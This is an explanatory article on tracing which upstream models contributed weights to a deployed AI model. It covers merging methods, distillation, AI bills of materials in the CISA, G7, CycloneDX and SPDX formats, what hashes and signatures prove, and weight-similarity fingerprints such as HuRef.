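# Tracing which upstream models contributed parts to a deployed AI model

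## How parts of other models end up in a deployed model

The provenance of an AI model is the history that connects its trained weights to those of earlier models. Training a large language model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power and data, while many finished models are free to download, so most developers take an existing model and alter it, average it with others, or build part of it into a new one. A product sold under one company's name may therefore contain weights from several companies. Anyone who has to settle a licence dispute, or find every product that contains a faulty model, needs to know a model's upstream models, which are the ones whose weights developers reused, in whole or part, to make it. Published records identify some of them. Identifying the rest requires evidence from the weights, the model's outputs, or marks that a developer planted before release.

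### Weights, layers and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The weights and the architecture, which fixes the order and shape of the calculation, together determine what the model computes. A smallish language model has about seven billion weights, a download of roughly 15 gigabytes. The weights are arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices, which are grouped into layers. A model of that size often has 32 layers, each passing its result to the next. In most current language models, a layer has two main components. Attention lets each word draw on the words before it, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, transforms each word's representation separately. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model handles. The tokenizer contains no trained weights, and two unrelated models can use the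 same one.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to improve the model's predictions. Developers save the weights periodically, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Fine-tuning resumes training from a finished checkpoint, the base model, on a smaller and more specialised dataset, such as medical questions or examples of polite conversation. Most tracing depends on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so each one stays close to its value in the base model.

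Fine-tuning also keeps the base model's neurons in the same order. A network's neurons have no natural order. If you shuffle the neurons of a hidden layer and rearrange the adjoining matrices to match, the outputs stay the same, but the stored numbers look quite different. Row 12 of a matrix in one model therefore has nothing to do with row 12 in a model trained from a separate random start. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that all the models fine-tuned from one foundation model typically share its ordering, however many generations separate them, so their rows do correspond.

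### Altering a single model

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Another method needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which the developer can ship separately or merge into the weights afterwards. Quantization, in its simplest form, involves no training and rounds each weight to a coarser scale so that the model takes less memory.

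Other alterations change the model's shape. Pruning removes weights, neurons or entire layers that contribute little, often with some further training to repair the damage. A developer can also make a model deeper by repeating its layers. The Korean company Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B this way. It took two copies of a 32-layer model, dropped the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, stacked the rest into a 48-layer model, and trained the result further. Hobbyists similarly stack layers from different fine-tunes and call the results frankenmerges. All of these changes make tracing harder because the parts of the new model no longer line up with those of the old one. Layer 30 of the new model may correspond to layer 22 of the old one, for example, and a comparison that pairs layers by number will miss the match.

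A developer can also turn a dense model, which uses all its weights on every word, into a mixture of experts. The developer copies each MLP block several times, adds a small router that sends each word to only a few of the copies, and continues training until the copies specialise. The attention weights can carry over unchanged. In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model this way from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. Foreign newspapers covered the dispute, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that no independent body could repeat the analysis.

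### Merging several models

Merging computes a new model's weights from those of two or more existing models, without training. It works best among models that share an architecture and a base model, because only in such models do weights at the same position play the same role. The usual tool is mergekit, an open-source program that reads a short configuration file listing the models to merge and the share of each.

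The simplest recipe is a weighted average, matrix by matrix:

W = αW_A + (1 − α)W_B

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, treats the two sets of weights as directions and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line. If θ is the angle between the parents and t is the fraction of the arc travelled, the parents' shares are sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ and sin(tθ)/sin θ. Using the arc usually makes little practical difference. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine between typical merge parents at 0.99 or above, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At a cosine of 0.99, the angle is about eight degrees, and a halfway slerp takes 0.501 of each parent where the plain average takes 0.5.

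Task arithmetic works with changes. Subtract the base model's weights B from a fine-tune's weights and the remainder is its task vector, a record of everything the fine-tuning did. The merge adds scaled task vectors back to the base:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

Adding scaled task vectors to a base model also produces a weighted sum of whole models. If the scales are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the base's share is 1 − (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). With scales of 0.6 and 0.4, the base cancels out and the result is an ordinary 60/40 average of the other two models. With scales of 0.8 and 0.7, the base's share is −0.5, so shares in a merge need not lie between 0 and 1. A developer can also give a task vector a negative scale to subtract a behaviour.

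TIES and DARE both edit the task vectors before adding them. Different fine-tunes often push the same weight in opposite directions, and averaging these changes partly cancels them. TIES discards the smallest changes, adds up the rest at each position to decide whether the weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. If one parent moved a weight by +0.03 and the other by −0.01, a plain average gives +0.01 and TIES gives +0.03. DARE deletes a random portion of each task vector and scales up the remaining changes to compensate. If it keeps 60% of the changes, it divides each by 0.6. Bin Adil and Aamir treat both methods as weighted sums in expectation, with deviations at individual weights. This is exact for DARE's random deletion but a looser approximation for TIES, as the example shows.

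Real merges combine these methods. Monarch-7B applies DARE and TIES together to three fine-tuned models, with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. A later model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from Monarch-7B, so it inherits from all three even though it is not a direct merge of them. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes two parents in shares that vary by layer and by type of matrix. In its attention matrices, one parent's share starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and reaches 1 in the last. In its MLP matrices, that parent's share starts at 1 and ends at 0. The first layer therefore takes its attention matrices entirely from one parent and its MLP matrices entirely from the other.

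### Attaching another model's encoder

To make a text-only language model handle images, a developer attaches a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a series of vectors, and trains a small connector to convert those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The encoder is usually ready-made and often comes from a different model family. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023), an early attempt to document such dependencies by hand, lists Google's PaLM-E as a combination of the language model PaLM and the vision model ViT-22B. PaLM-E's 562 billion parameters are the sum of PaLM's 540 billion and ViT-22B's 22 billion. Encoders are also interchangeable to some extent. Stability AI made its image-editing tool Stable Diffusion Reimagine by replacing Stable Diffusion's text encoder with an image encoder.

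A transplanted component is a part copied from one model into another. It can be contentious even when the rest of the model is original. For example, critics of a model from the Korean company Naver objected to its vision encoder, which they traced to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The example assistant is an invented chatbot that answers questions about text and pictures, and a company sells it as its own product. Its language model is a 60/40 linear merge of A and B, two fine-tunes of the same base model, so each weight is 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's. Its vision encoder, V, comes from a different model family, and the company copied its weights exactly. The company trained only the connector between the language model and the vision encoder.

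### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the strict form, the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In a looser form, the developer may have the teacher write questions, answers or chains of reasoning and add that synthetic text to the student's training data. Neither form copies any weights, but the student can still resemble the teacher. Even with a different number of layers, a different tokenizer and its own random starting weights, it can pick up the teacher's phrasing and some of its errors.

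NVIDIA's Nemotron models illustrate both routes. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, used documentation to group 46 of them by the weights they started from. Twenty-seven started from Qwen weights, ten from NVIDIA's own and nine from Meta's Llama. NVIDIA also documents using Qwen models to generate synthetic data, so a Nemotron model with no Qwen weights may still have been trained on text generated by Qwen models.

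Chang and colleagues then looked up each model's nearest neighbours in two catalogues, one that compares weights and one that compares behaviour on fixed inputs. In the weight catalogue, Qwen models made up 11.9% of the NVIDIA-native group's neighbours and 12.0% of all models, which is no sign of a link. In the behaviour catalogue, the figures were 20.4% and 14.9%, as one would expect if Qwen's text had left a trace. This evidence is weak because the NVIDIA-native groups had nine and ten members, the catalogues held different models, and similar architectures or training data could produce the same resemblance. Chang and colleagues do not attribute the resemblance to any particular teacher.

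### What counts as provenance

Whether learning from another model's text counts as provenance depends on the definition. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution* defines provenance narrowly, as "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models have a provenance link if the developer of one started training from the other's checkpoint, distilled from the other model, transformed that model mechanically (by quantizing, pruning, merging or converting it), or copied it byte for byte. Links are also transitive, so the example assistant has a link to the base model as well as to A, B and V, even if the company that assembled it never downloaded the base.

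Cisco's definition excludes several kinds of similarity between models. OpenLLaMA has Llama 2's architecture and tokenizer, but its developers trained it from scratch, so Cisco classes the two as independent. The 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 are also independent, despite sharing a name and maker, because neither was derived from the other's weights. The same goes for models that share only a training objective, a vocabulary or a random seed. Cisco argues that if resemblance were enough, a licence could reach every model in an architecture family, and audits would produce many false alarms. The definition therefore leaves out some influences that matter a good deal to some people. Chang and colleagues address this by placing weight provenance within a wider scheme of six categories of supply-chain information.

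| Category | What it covers | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | The company that sells it, and the developers of A, B, the base and V |
| Model-weight provenance | The chain of checkpoints, fine-tunes, formal distillation, merges, pruning and other changes to trained weights | The base, then A and B, then the 60/40 merge; V copied whole |
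| Data provenance | Sources and treatment of the data for training and evaluation | The base model's text, the fine-tuning sets for A and B, the images behind V |
| Model-mediated training influence | Models that generated synthetic data, labels, critiques, reasoning traces or reward signals | Any model that wrote training examples for A without giving it weights |
| Operational control | Who hosts or updates the system, or keeps technical authority over it | Whoever runs the servers, possibly none of the upstream developers |
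| Behavioural characteristics | Observed similarities, which are evidence about provenance and do not define it | Answers that resemble A's |

Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as weight provenance, but they class training on synthetic data alone as model-mediated influence. Yet a student model shares no weights with its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method that compares weights can detect distillation. Two models can therefore have a provenance link under Cisco's definition even when every weight test shows no relation. Distillation is also hard to separate from training on synthetic data, since both involve training on another model's outputs, and Cisco lists synthetic-data pipelines among the developments that blur the boundary. Investigators do better to report shared weights and distillation as separate findings, even if a definition groups them together.

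### Four questions that need different evidence

"Did this company use that model?" is really several questions, and a test that answers one of them may be useless for the next.

The first step is to test whether two models are related at all, by comparing their similarity score with the scores of pairs known to be unrelated. The example assistant would score very high against A and B. It would also score high against the base and against C, a third fine-tune of that base that contributed nothing to the assistant, so a high score may reflect only common descent.

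Similarity cannot show which of two related models is the parent, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The nearest model is not always the parent either. Horwitz and colleagues note that when a developer trains several variants from one base with slightly different settings, the variants can be closer to each other than to the base. They use upload times to identify the parent. Among more than 400,000 documented relationships on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of cases. This rule works well for mapping a population of models but is weaker in a dispute, where a developer may have kept a model private for months before uploading it. Chang and colleagues' similarity statistic also doesn't give the direction of descent, so they took it from release documents.

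A score for the whole model can also fail to show which part someone took. In PaLM-E, the vision model accounts for about 4% of the parameters. If the example assistant has similar proportions, an average over all its weights will mostly reflect the language model and barely reflect V. The investigator has to compare encoder with encoder and layer with layer, and needs candidates from other model families.

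The proportions of a merge are even harder to determine. A and B are both so close to their base that the assistant is almost identical to each of them, and raw similarity scores barely differ between a 60/40 merge and a 50/50 one. Recovering the proportions requires the task vectors, and computing those requires the weights of the right candidate parents and of the base or a model close to it. The proportions may also be different for every layer, as in NeuralPipe.

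### How much of the record is missing

All this would matter less if developers reliably recorded what they used. Hugging Face, which hosts most openly available models, offers the best view of their habits. Its *Models* page showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from the 1.86 million that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted in the summer of 2025. A few model families account for much of the reuse. Qwen alone had 151,448 derivatives on the site in 2026 and gained roughly 180 to 210 more each day, according to Hugging Face figures that Constellation Research quotes.

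Uploaders can name a parent model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named one. Some of the rest have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch, but how many is unknown. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that over 60% of the family graph is unknown. Bin Adil and Aamir take their figure for models without documented parentage from that estimate, so the two are not independent.

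Studies disagree about how many models are documented. Horwitz and colleagues report in one place that over half of all models lack a model card, the descriptive page that accompanies a model, and in another that over 60% lack one. Laufer and colleagues, who downloaded every card they could find, counted one for 67.04% of models. Some of the gap may come from differences in what counts as a card. The shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' collection had 11 characters, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A parent model's card was also, on average, about twice as long as its child's.

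Even a correct record of a model's source becomes less useful if the source disappears. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others named as their source had since disappeared from the site. One of them, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, left 3,038 broken references. Long chains make such losses worse, and some of the families that Laufer and colleagues mapped run to nearly 40 generations.

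Merges are a partial exception. Laufer and colleagues found them considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, but Horwitz and colleagues observed that the popular merging programs typically write the parents' names into the model card. A merge may therefore be better documented than an ordinary fine-tune if its maker leaves that text in place. The text would not help anyone trace the example assistant if its company deleted the card before shipping. Commercial products may never have had a public card. When Bommasani and colleagues tabulated the models of early 2023, the dependencies column was blank for both GPT-4 and Claude. Customers of such products can start by asking the supplier for a declaration, ideally as a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components, their suppliers and how they are related.

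## Checking what the supplier has declared

A supplier's own record is the easiest evidence to obtain about which upstream models went into a product. It also simplifies later tests, because a list of declared parents cuts the candidates for weight comparison from millions of public models to a handful. The record's weakness is that the supplier writes it, and a customer who lacks the weights has few ways to confirm it.

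### What a bill of materials contains

Software companies took the idea of a bill of materials from manufacturing. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which each component can have subcomponents that have subcomponents of their own. When someone finds a flaw in a common software library, a company with good SBOMs can search them for the library's name instead of examining every program it runs. Two widely used file formats are CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, develops, and SPDX, which the Linux Foundation hosts.

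An inventory of parts suits software libraries better than it suits models. A program usually contains its libraries more or less intact and stops working without them, whereas a fine-tuned model does not contain its base model as a separate item and still runs if the base is no longer available. An investigator needs to know which models the deployed model was derived from, and a list of parts has no obvious place to record that.

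### The G7 elements for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters. Ten elements concern the record itself, nine the AI system as a whole, thirteen its models and ten its datasets. The other eight are in the clusters for infrastructure, security and performance indicators.

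The models cluster matters most for tracing. Its stated purpose includes recording, for each model, "how its weights were produced". Five elements identify the model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer. The identifier should be machine-readable, such as a package URL, a standard address format for software. The producer element can name every company involved in pre-training or fine-tuning. For the example assistant's language model, it could list the developers of A, B and the base, but it would not show which company made which model.

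Two more elements record a hash (a short string computed from a file) and the name of the algorithm that computed it. The working group gives "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts" as its example of what to hash, so a supplier could hash a configuration file and leave out the weights.

The working group splits the information about how the weights were produced across several elements. Under training properties, the supplier describes techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or links to a document that does. Parent models go in the model description, a free-text element for the model's "capabilities, known limitations, and lineage". The examples of lineage are a predecessor that the developer fine-tuned, a model used for distillation, and known derivatives. The working group's document does not mention merging.

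A supplier could also record descent in the dependency element, which can state that one component is "largely derived" from another. The working group wrote this with copied and modified software in mind, but it could also describe a fine-tune. It fits a merge less well, because A contributed 60% of the assistant's language model and B 40%, and it is unclear whether that makes the model "largely derived" from B. For synthetic training data, the dataset provenance element covers how the data was made, so a careful supplier would name the teacher model there.

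### CISA's general elements

CISA and 17 partner agencies published their list on 29 July 2026 to replace one from 2021. It applies to all software and has 17 data fields. Nine describe the record, including its author, signature and timestamp. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The list has no extra fields for AI, and CISA refers readers to the G7 document for those.

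Some of CISA's definitions make it harder to trace a model. CISA defines a dependency as a component that is "necessary for the operation of the other". V qualifies because the assistant needs it to read pictures, but A, B and the base do not, because the merged weights have replaced them. CISA also lets suppliers leave out non-code files and defines the hash as that of an "executable" artifact, while weights are data. It does count AI systems as components, so a supplier would struggle to defend omitting the model altogether, but the wording allows an entry with little detail. CISA also allows only one producer per component, while the G7 list allows several for a model.

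If a supplier leaves a required field empty, CISA asks it to state whether it does not know the answer or is withholding it. A company that ran a merge itself had to list the parent models in mergekit's configuration file, so it cannot believably answer "unknown". If the supplier withholds essential data, customers may treat the record as incomplete. CISA also asks suppliers to provide a new record with every release and to correct errors promptly.

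CISA reasons that a record's recipient can safely ignore new flaws in any component the record does not list. This is reasonable for a library but not for a model. A flaw in the base model can survive in A, in B and in their merge, yet a record for the merge that follows CISA's definition of a dependency would not list the base model, A or B.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX express ancestry

CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) explains that a supplier declares each model as a component and lists the models it came from under `ancestors`, part of a set of fields called a pedigree. The list can hold "zero or more components", so the supplier can name all the parents of a merged model. Each ancestor is a full component entry and can have its own pedigree, so the record can also show the base model those parents came from.

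The guide's worked example is a version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from the company Unsloth, with Meta's original as its only ancestor. The ancestor entry gives a name, a publisher and an address, but no version or hash. If Meta later changed the files at that address, a reader could not tell which ones Unsloth had used, so a useful record needs the exact version of each parent.

The guide lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters as ways of deriving a model, but not merging. The other pedigree fields come from ordinary software. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* page describes `commits`, `patches` and `diff`, which record edits to source code and are of little use for recording billions of changed numbers. A supplier could describe the merge in the `notes` field, which the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, a reference page for a software library,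 defines as a plain text string. The supplier could instead create custom properties, which are named values such as `acme:merge:share = 0.6`, but a program can interpret these only if its developers know what the names mean. The guide also covers manufacturing information for a model, which is a sensible place to describe the merge run.

SPDX works with relationships instead. Each one links an element to one or more others, and the name of the relationship completes a sentence. The SPDX 3.0.1 list includes `descendantOf`, which can point to several parents at once, but no relationship for merging and none that carries a proportion. It does have a vocabulary for builds, the processes that turn inputs into outputs, and a supplier could use it to describe the assistant's merge:

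- merged model `descendantOf` A and B
- A `descendantOf` base; B `descendantOf` base
- merge run `hasInput` A and B
- merge run `usesTool` mergekit
- configuration file `configures` merge run
- merge run `hasOutput` merged model
- V `copiedTo` the assistant's vision encoder

The shares of 0.6 and 0.4 are in the configuration file, not in these lines. The supplier can attach and hash that file, which is better than typing the shares into a comment, particularly for a merge with as many different shares as NeuralPipe. If V is inside a larger weight file, SPDX (2024) allows records for portions of files, which it calls snippets.

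| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several parents | Yes, as a list under `ancestors` | Yes, with `descendantOf` |
| Merge method | No pedigree field of its own; use `notes`, a custom property or manufacturing information | No merge relationship; a build entry can name the tool and configuration file |
| Proportions | `notes`, a custom property or an attached file | Free text or the attached configuration file |
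| Origin of a single component | Yes, if the component has its own entry and ancestors | Yes, with `contains` and `copiedTo` or `descendantOf` |

New versions of both formats are on the way. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), a talk given in February 2026, reported that the release candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The release candidate is for testing, and SPDX warns that features may still change. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma International expected in December. Version 2.0 is designed to record the author, method, confidence and evidence for every determination, and to hold an auditor's conclusion alongside the supplier's. An investigator who found an undeclared parent model could then add the finding without overwriting the supplier's declaration.

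### A record for the example assistant

The table below compares a full record for the example assistant with a minimal one, which follows CISA's general elements as narrowly as their wording allows.

| Field | Full record | Minimal record |
|---|---|---|
| Record author, timestamp and signature | The company, the date of the last edit, and its digital signature | The same |
| Product name, version and producer | Example assistant 1.0, the company | The same |
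| Components | Merged language model, vision encoder, connector, software that runs them | One model file, software that runs it |
| Hashes | One for every weight file, with the algorithm | One for the model file |
| Language model: parents | A and B, each with developer, exact version and hash | Absent |
| Language model: earlier ancestors | The base, as parent of both A and B, with version and hash | Absent |
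| Language model: merge method | Linear merge; mergekit and its version | Absent |
| Language model: proportions | 0.6 A and 0.4 B in every layer; configuration file attached, with its hash | Absent |
| Language model: later training | None | Absent |
| Vision encoder: origin | Exact copy of V, with V's developer, version and hash | Absent |
| Connector: origin | Trained by the company from random weights | Absent |
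| Datasets | The connector's training data; links to the documentation of A, B and V; base model's data marked "unknown" | Absent |
| Licences | Those of the base, A, B and V, and the company's own terms | The company's own terms |

The minimal record looks credible because it has a producer, a version, a hash and a signature, and every entry is true. Its most debatable omission is V, because the assistant needs V to work. CISA regards functional code copied from another project as effectively a dependency, but says only that a supplier "may" list it as one. To satisfy the G7 list as well, the company would have to mention lineage in the model description, and "built on open-weight language models" would arguably be enough.

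Because of these omissions, a customer who learns of a flaw in V or the base and searches the record for that model will find nothing. A lawyer who needed to check B's licence would not know that B was involved.

If the entry "later training: none" is true, the language model's weights equal 0.6A + 0.4B, apart from rounding, and anyone who has A and B can check this. If the company had fine-tuned the merge afterwards, the weights would match the declared recipe only approximately.

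### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the assistant's encoder file has the same hash as V's published file, the two files are identical, and the customer can establish that the company copied V without using statistics.

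A hash can confirm an exact copy, but it cannot show that one model descends from another once any weight has changed. Hash functions scramble their input by design, so changing one weight from 0.0213 to 0.0214 produces a completely different string. Changing the file format or renaming a matrix inside the file has the same effect, so a mismatch means very little. The hashes of A, its base and the merge look as unrelated as those of three models from different companies, even though their weights are nearly the same.

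A digital signature links a file to a person or company. The signer produces it from the file's hash and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It reliably identifies the signer only if nobody else can use the private key.

Neither property shows where the weights came from. Suppose a company downloads model A, changes nothing, and signs the file as its own. The signature is valid, but a customer could still catch the copying by comparing the file's hash with A's. If the company trains A for a single step before signing, the signature is still valid but the hashes no longer match.

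A supplier can also sign the bill of materials, which protects the document but not the model. CISA says the signature gives assurance about who signed the information and whether anyone modified it afterwards. CISA's minimum elements don't cover checking that the information is accurate and complete. The signature can still help in a dispute, because a company that signed a false list of parent models can hardly argue later that somebody else wrote it.

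### Signed statements that travel with components

A supplier can sign its own record, but it usually has to accept the history of A and B without verifying it. Several proposals address this by having each developer sign a statement about its own step, so the statements accumulate as the model passes between companies. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials.

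TAIBOM gives every dataset, piece of training code, configuration and set of weights a signed, versioned entry containing its hash. The entry for a trained system points to the hashes of the data and code that went into it. The weights link to that system, and the entry for the deployed product links to the weights and the code that runs them. If someone swaps the weights after testing, the new file's hash does not match the signed entry, and verification fails.

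For the example assistant, the scheme would work roughly like this. A's developer signs a statement that the file with hash *h*₁ is a fine-tune of the base, whose file has hash *h*₀. The company signs a statement that its language model is a 60/40 merge of the files with hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂. A customer can then check that *h*₁ is the same in both statements. The company cannot change the statement about A's origin without detection, because it does not have A's developer's signing key.

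The company can still misdescribe its own step, for example by leaving out B or naming a parent with a more convenient licence. The hashes identify the files a signer is referring to, but the claim that one file was made from another still depends on the signer's honesty. TAIBOM also centres on training from data. Safronov and colleagues describe classes including training data, training code and weights, but none for a parent model or a merge. Extending TAIBOM to cover these looks feasible, since it already treats weights as a kind of data.

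Safronov and colleagues rate TAIBOM above model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX on four tasks, such as detecting tampering. The comparison is qualitative and includes their own system, and part of it seems unfair to recent versions of SPDX. They write that SPDX cannot relate code to the models it produces, but the build input and output relationships in SPDX 3.0.1 appear able to do this. Their criticism of model cards is stronger, because developers write the cards themselves and nothing in a card ties its text to a particular set of weights.

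### How complete records are in practice

Measurements of the completeness of AI bills of materials are hard to find. The closest evidence is from Hugging Face, where Horwitz and colleagues found that most models name no parent. Commercial suppliers may do better or worse, depending on whether a large customer insists on complete records.

The formats have few mandatory fields. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer group designed the AI and dataset parts of SPDX 3.0. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, making five mandatory for models and six for datasets. It deliberately put adoption ahead of completeness and chose mandatory fields that real projects were likely to have already. That choice is defensible, since a stricter standard would not help if nobody used it, but it means that a file can conform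 to SPDX and still contain little information. In addition to the mandatory fields, SPDX's *AI* profile, which covers models, requires each model to have a relationship to a licence.

Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the result against regulations and six industry use cases, interviewed ten practitioners and ran a case study at a multinational company. This is evidence that the fields can hold the information auditors want, but it doesn't show how often suppliers fill in the optional ones.

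Automation saves labour but does not fill in missing information. In October, SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) introduced Pitloom, a tool that builds SPDX records from the metadata in common model file formats. If a company has deleted the parent models' names from that metadata, such a tool will still produce a valid record without them.

Most of these provisions are also voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that its elements are not mandatory, and CISA says that its own elements create no new requirements. SPDX has mandatory fields, but they bind only those who want to claim conformance. A briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will bind companies once in effect. Customers can set requirements without waiting for legislation,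 and CISA recommends putting expectations about SBOMs into contracts. For a model, useful clauses would require the supplier to provide the parent models' exact versions and hashes and the merge configuration file, and to mark any gap as "unknown" or "withheld".

### Checks that expose a false or incomplete record

The quickest check is to read the record for gaps. If a language model has no declared parent, either the supplier trained it from scratch, which leaves plenty of other evidence, or the record is incomplete. In CycloneDX, a supplier can also mark a list of components as "complete". If a component is missing from a list marked this way, the record is false, not just unfinished.

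The next step is to compare the record with other documents. A parent model's release date should be no later than its child's, and the declared licence should be compatible with the parents' licences. If A's public page names a different base from the one in the record, at least one of them is wrong. Bennet describes a demonstration tool that collects metadata about a model from several sources and flags conflicts between them, for example over licensing.

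A customer who has the model's files can also check that the parameter counts of the declared parts add up to the total, as they should and as PaLM-E's did. The configuration file usually gives the name of the software class that runs the model. CycloneDX's guide, for example, takes the name `QWenLMHeadModel` for Qwen-7B from such a file. Finding that name in a product declared as wholly original would justify a closer look, but it would not prove copying, because a company can train its own weights in somebody else's architecture, as OpenLLaMA's developers did.

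Next, the customer recomputes the hash of every delivered file and compares it with the record, which catches substitutions and clerical errors. If the supplier describes a component as an exact copy, the customer also compares its hash with that of the original developer's file. If the company has packed V into one large file with the language model, the file hashes will differ even though V has not changed. In that case, the customer can extract each matrix, convert both versions to the same number format, and hash the matrices one by one.

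The most decisive way to check a declared merge is to run it again. The customer downloads A and B, computes 0.6A + 0.4B, and compares the result with the language model in the assistant. The file hashes may not match, because different hardware or software can round the last digit differently. But the weights should agree to within rounding error, which for a common 16-bit format (bfloat16) is at most about 0.4% of each weight. Agreement at that level across billions of weights cannot be a coincidence. For a DARE merge, the customer also needs the random seed used to choose which changes to delete. A successful rerun confirms only the last step, so the customer still relies on the declaration of A's developer for A's own ancestry.

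These checks have two limits. A customer who can reach the assistant only through the company's servers has no weights to hash or to compare with a rerun merge. A supplier can also omit a parent without creating any inconsistency. Suppose the company declares that its language model is a further fine-tune of A and doesn't mention B. The dates, licences, hashes and signatures could all be in order, and there is no declared merge to rerun. To find B, an investigator has to pick candidates that are not in the record and compare their weights with the assistant's.

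## Testing whether two sets of weights are related

An investigator who suspects that a supplier left a parent model out of its record can compare the deployed model's weights with those of public models. This requires access to the weights but doesn't depend on the supplier being honest. It relies on passive fingerprints, which are measurable traits that nobody deliberately put in the model.

### Comparing weights directly

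The simplest comparison takes the same matrix from both models, writes each out as a long list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The investigator can also join all of each model's matrices into one long vector and compute a single cosine between the two models. Fine-tuning barely lowers this cosine because it changes each weight only slightly. If the total change has 2% of the original vector's length and is perpendicular to it, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.02²), or 0.9998. A 10% change still gives 0.995.

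*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had made from it and with four unrelated models of the same architecture. The ten descendants had similarity scores between 0.996 and 0.9998, even though some had further training in Chinese or had learned to handle images. The unrelated models scored between 0.010 and 0.015.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a developer could lower the cosine on purpose. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty for resembling the original weights. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 62.5 without the penalty, 40.3 once the cosine had dropped to 0.97, and 33.4 at 0.87, which is close to guessing. They concluded that a model can hardly keep its base model's abilities without keeping a high cosine.

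That conclusion is too strong. Llemma is a working mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through extensive further training. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured its cosine similarity with Llama 2 at only 0.51, an angle of about 60 degrees. Forcing the weights away from the base ruins a model, but a long, ordinary training run can move them further without harm.

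Reordering the hidden units also lowers the cosine. This is a function-preserving change, meaning a rewriting of the weights that leaves the model's outputs the same. HuRef gets around it by multiplying matrices together so that the rewriting cancels out. In attention, for example, the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, together determine how much each word draws on the others. Someone can multiply W_Q by almost any matrix and undo the effect in W_K, which changes both matrices but not the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. HuRef uses the product

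X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

where X holds the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) of 4,096 rare tokens. Rare tokens are a good choice because later training changes them least. Putting X on both sides cancels any reordering of the embedding's own dimensions. HuRef adds two similar products, one for attention's other two matrices and one for the MLP.

On the same 14 models, the cosines of these products were at least 0.91 for the descendants and at most about 0.03 for the others. HuRef can also turn the products into a generated image of a dog, which a developer can publish as a fingerprint for people to compare by eye without seeing any weights.

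### Why a raw score needs a reference point

Whether a score of 0.7 is high depends on how unrelated models score, not on what pure chance would produce. Two random lists of seven billion numbers that average zero would typically have a cosine of around 0.00001, but the unrelated models in Zeng and colleagues' comparison scored about a thousand times higher. This is probably because some weights, such as the scaling factors that keep signals at a steady size, are mostly positive in every model of this design. An investigator who treated any score above chance as a sign of copying would have wrongly suspected all four developers.

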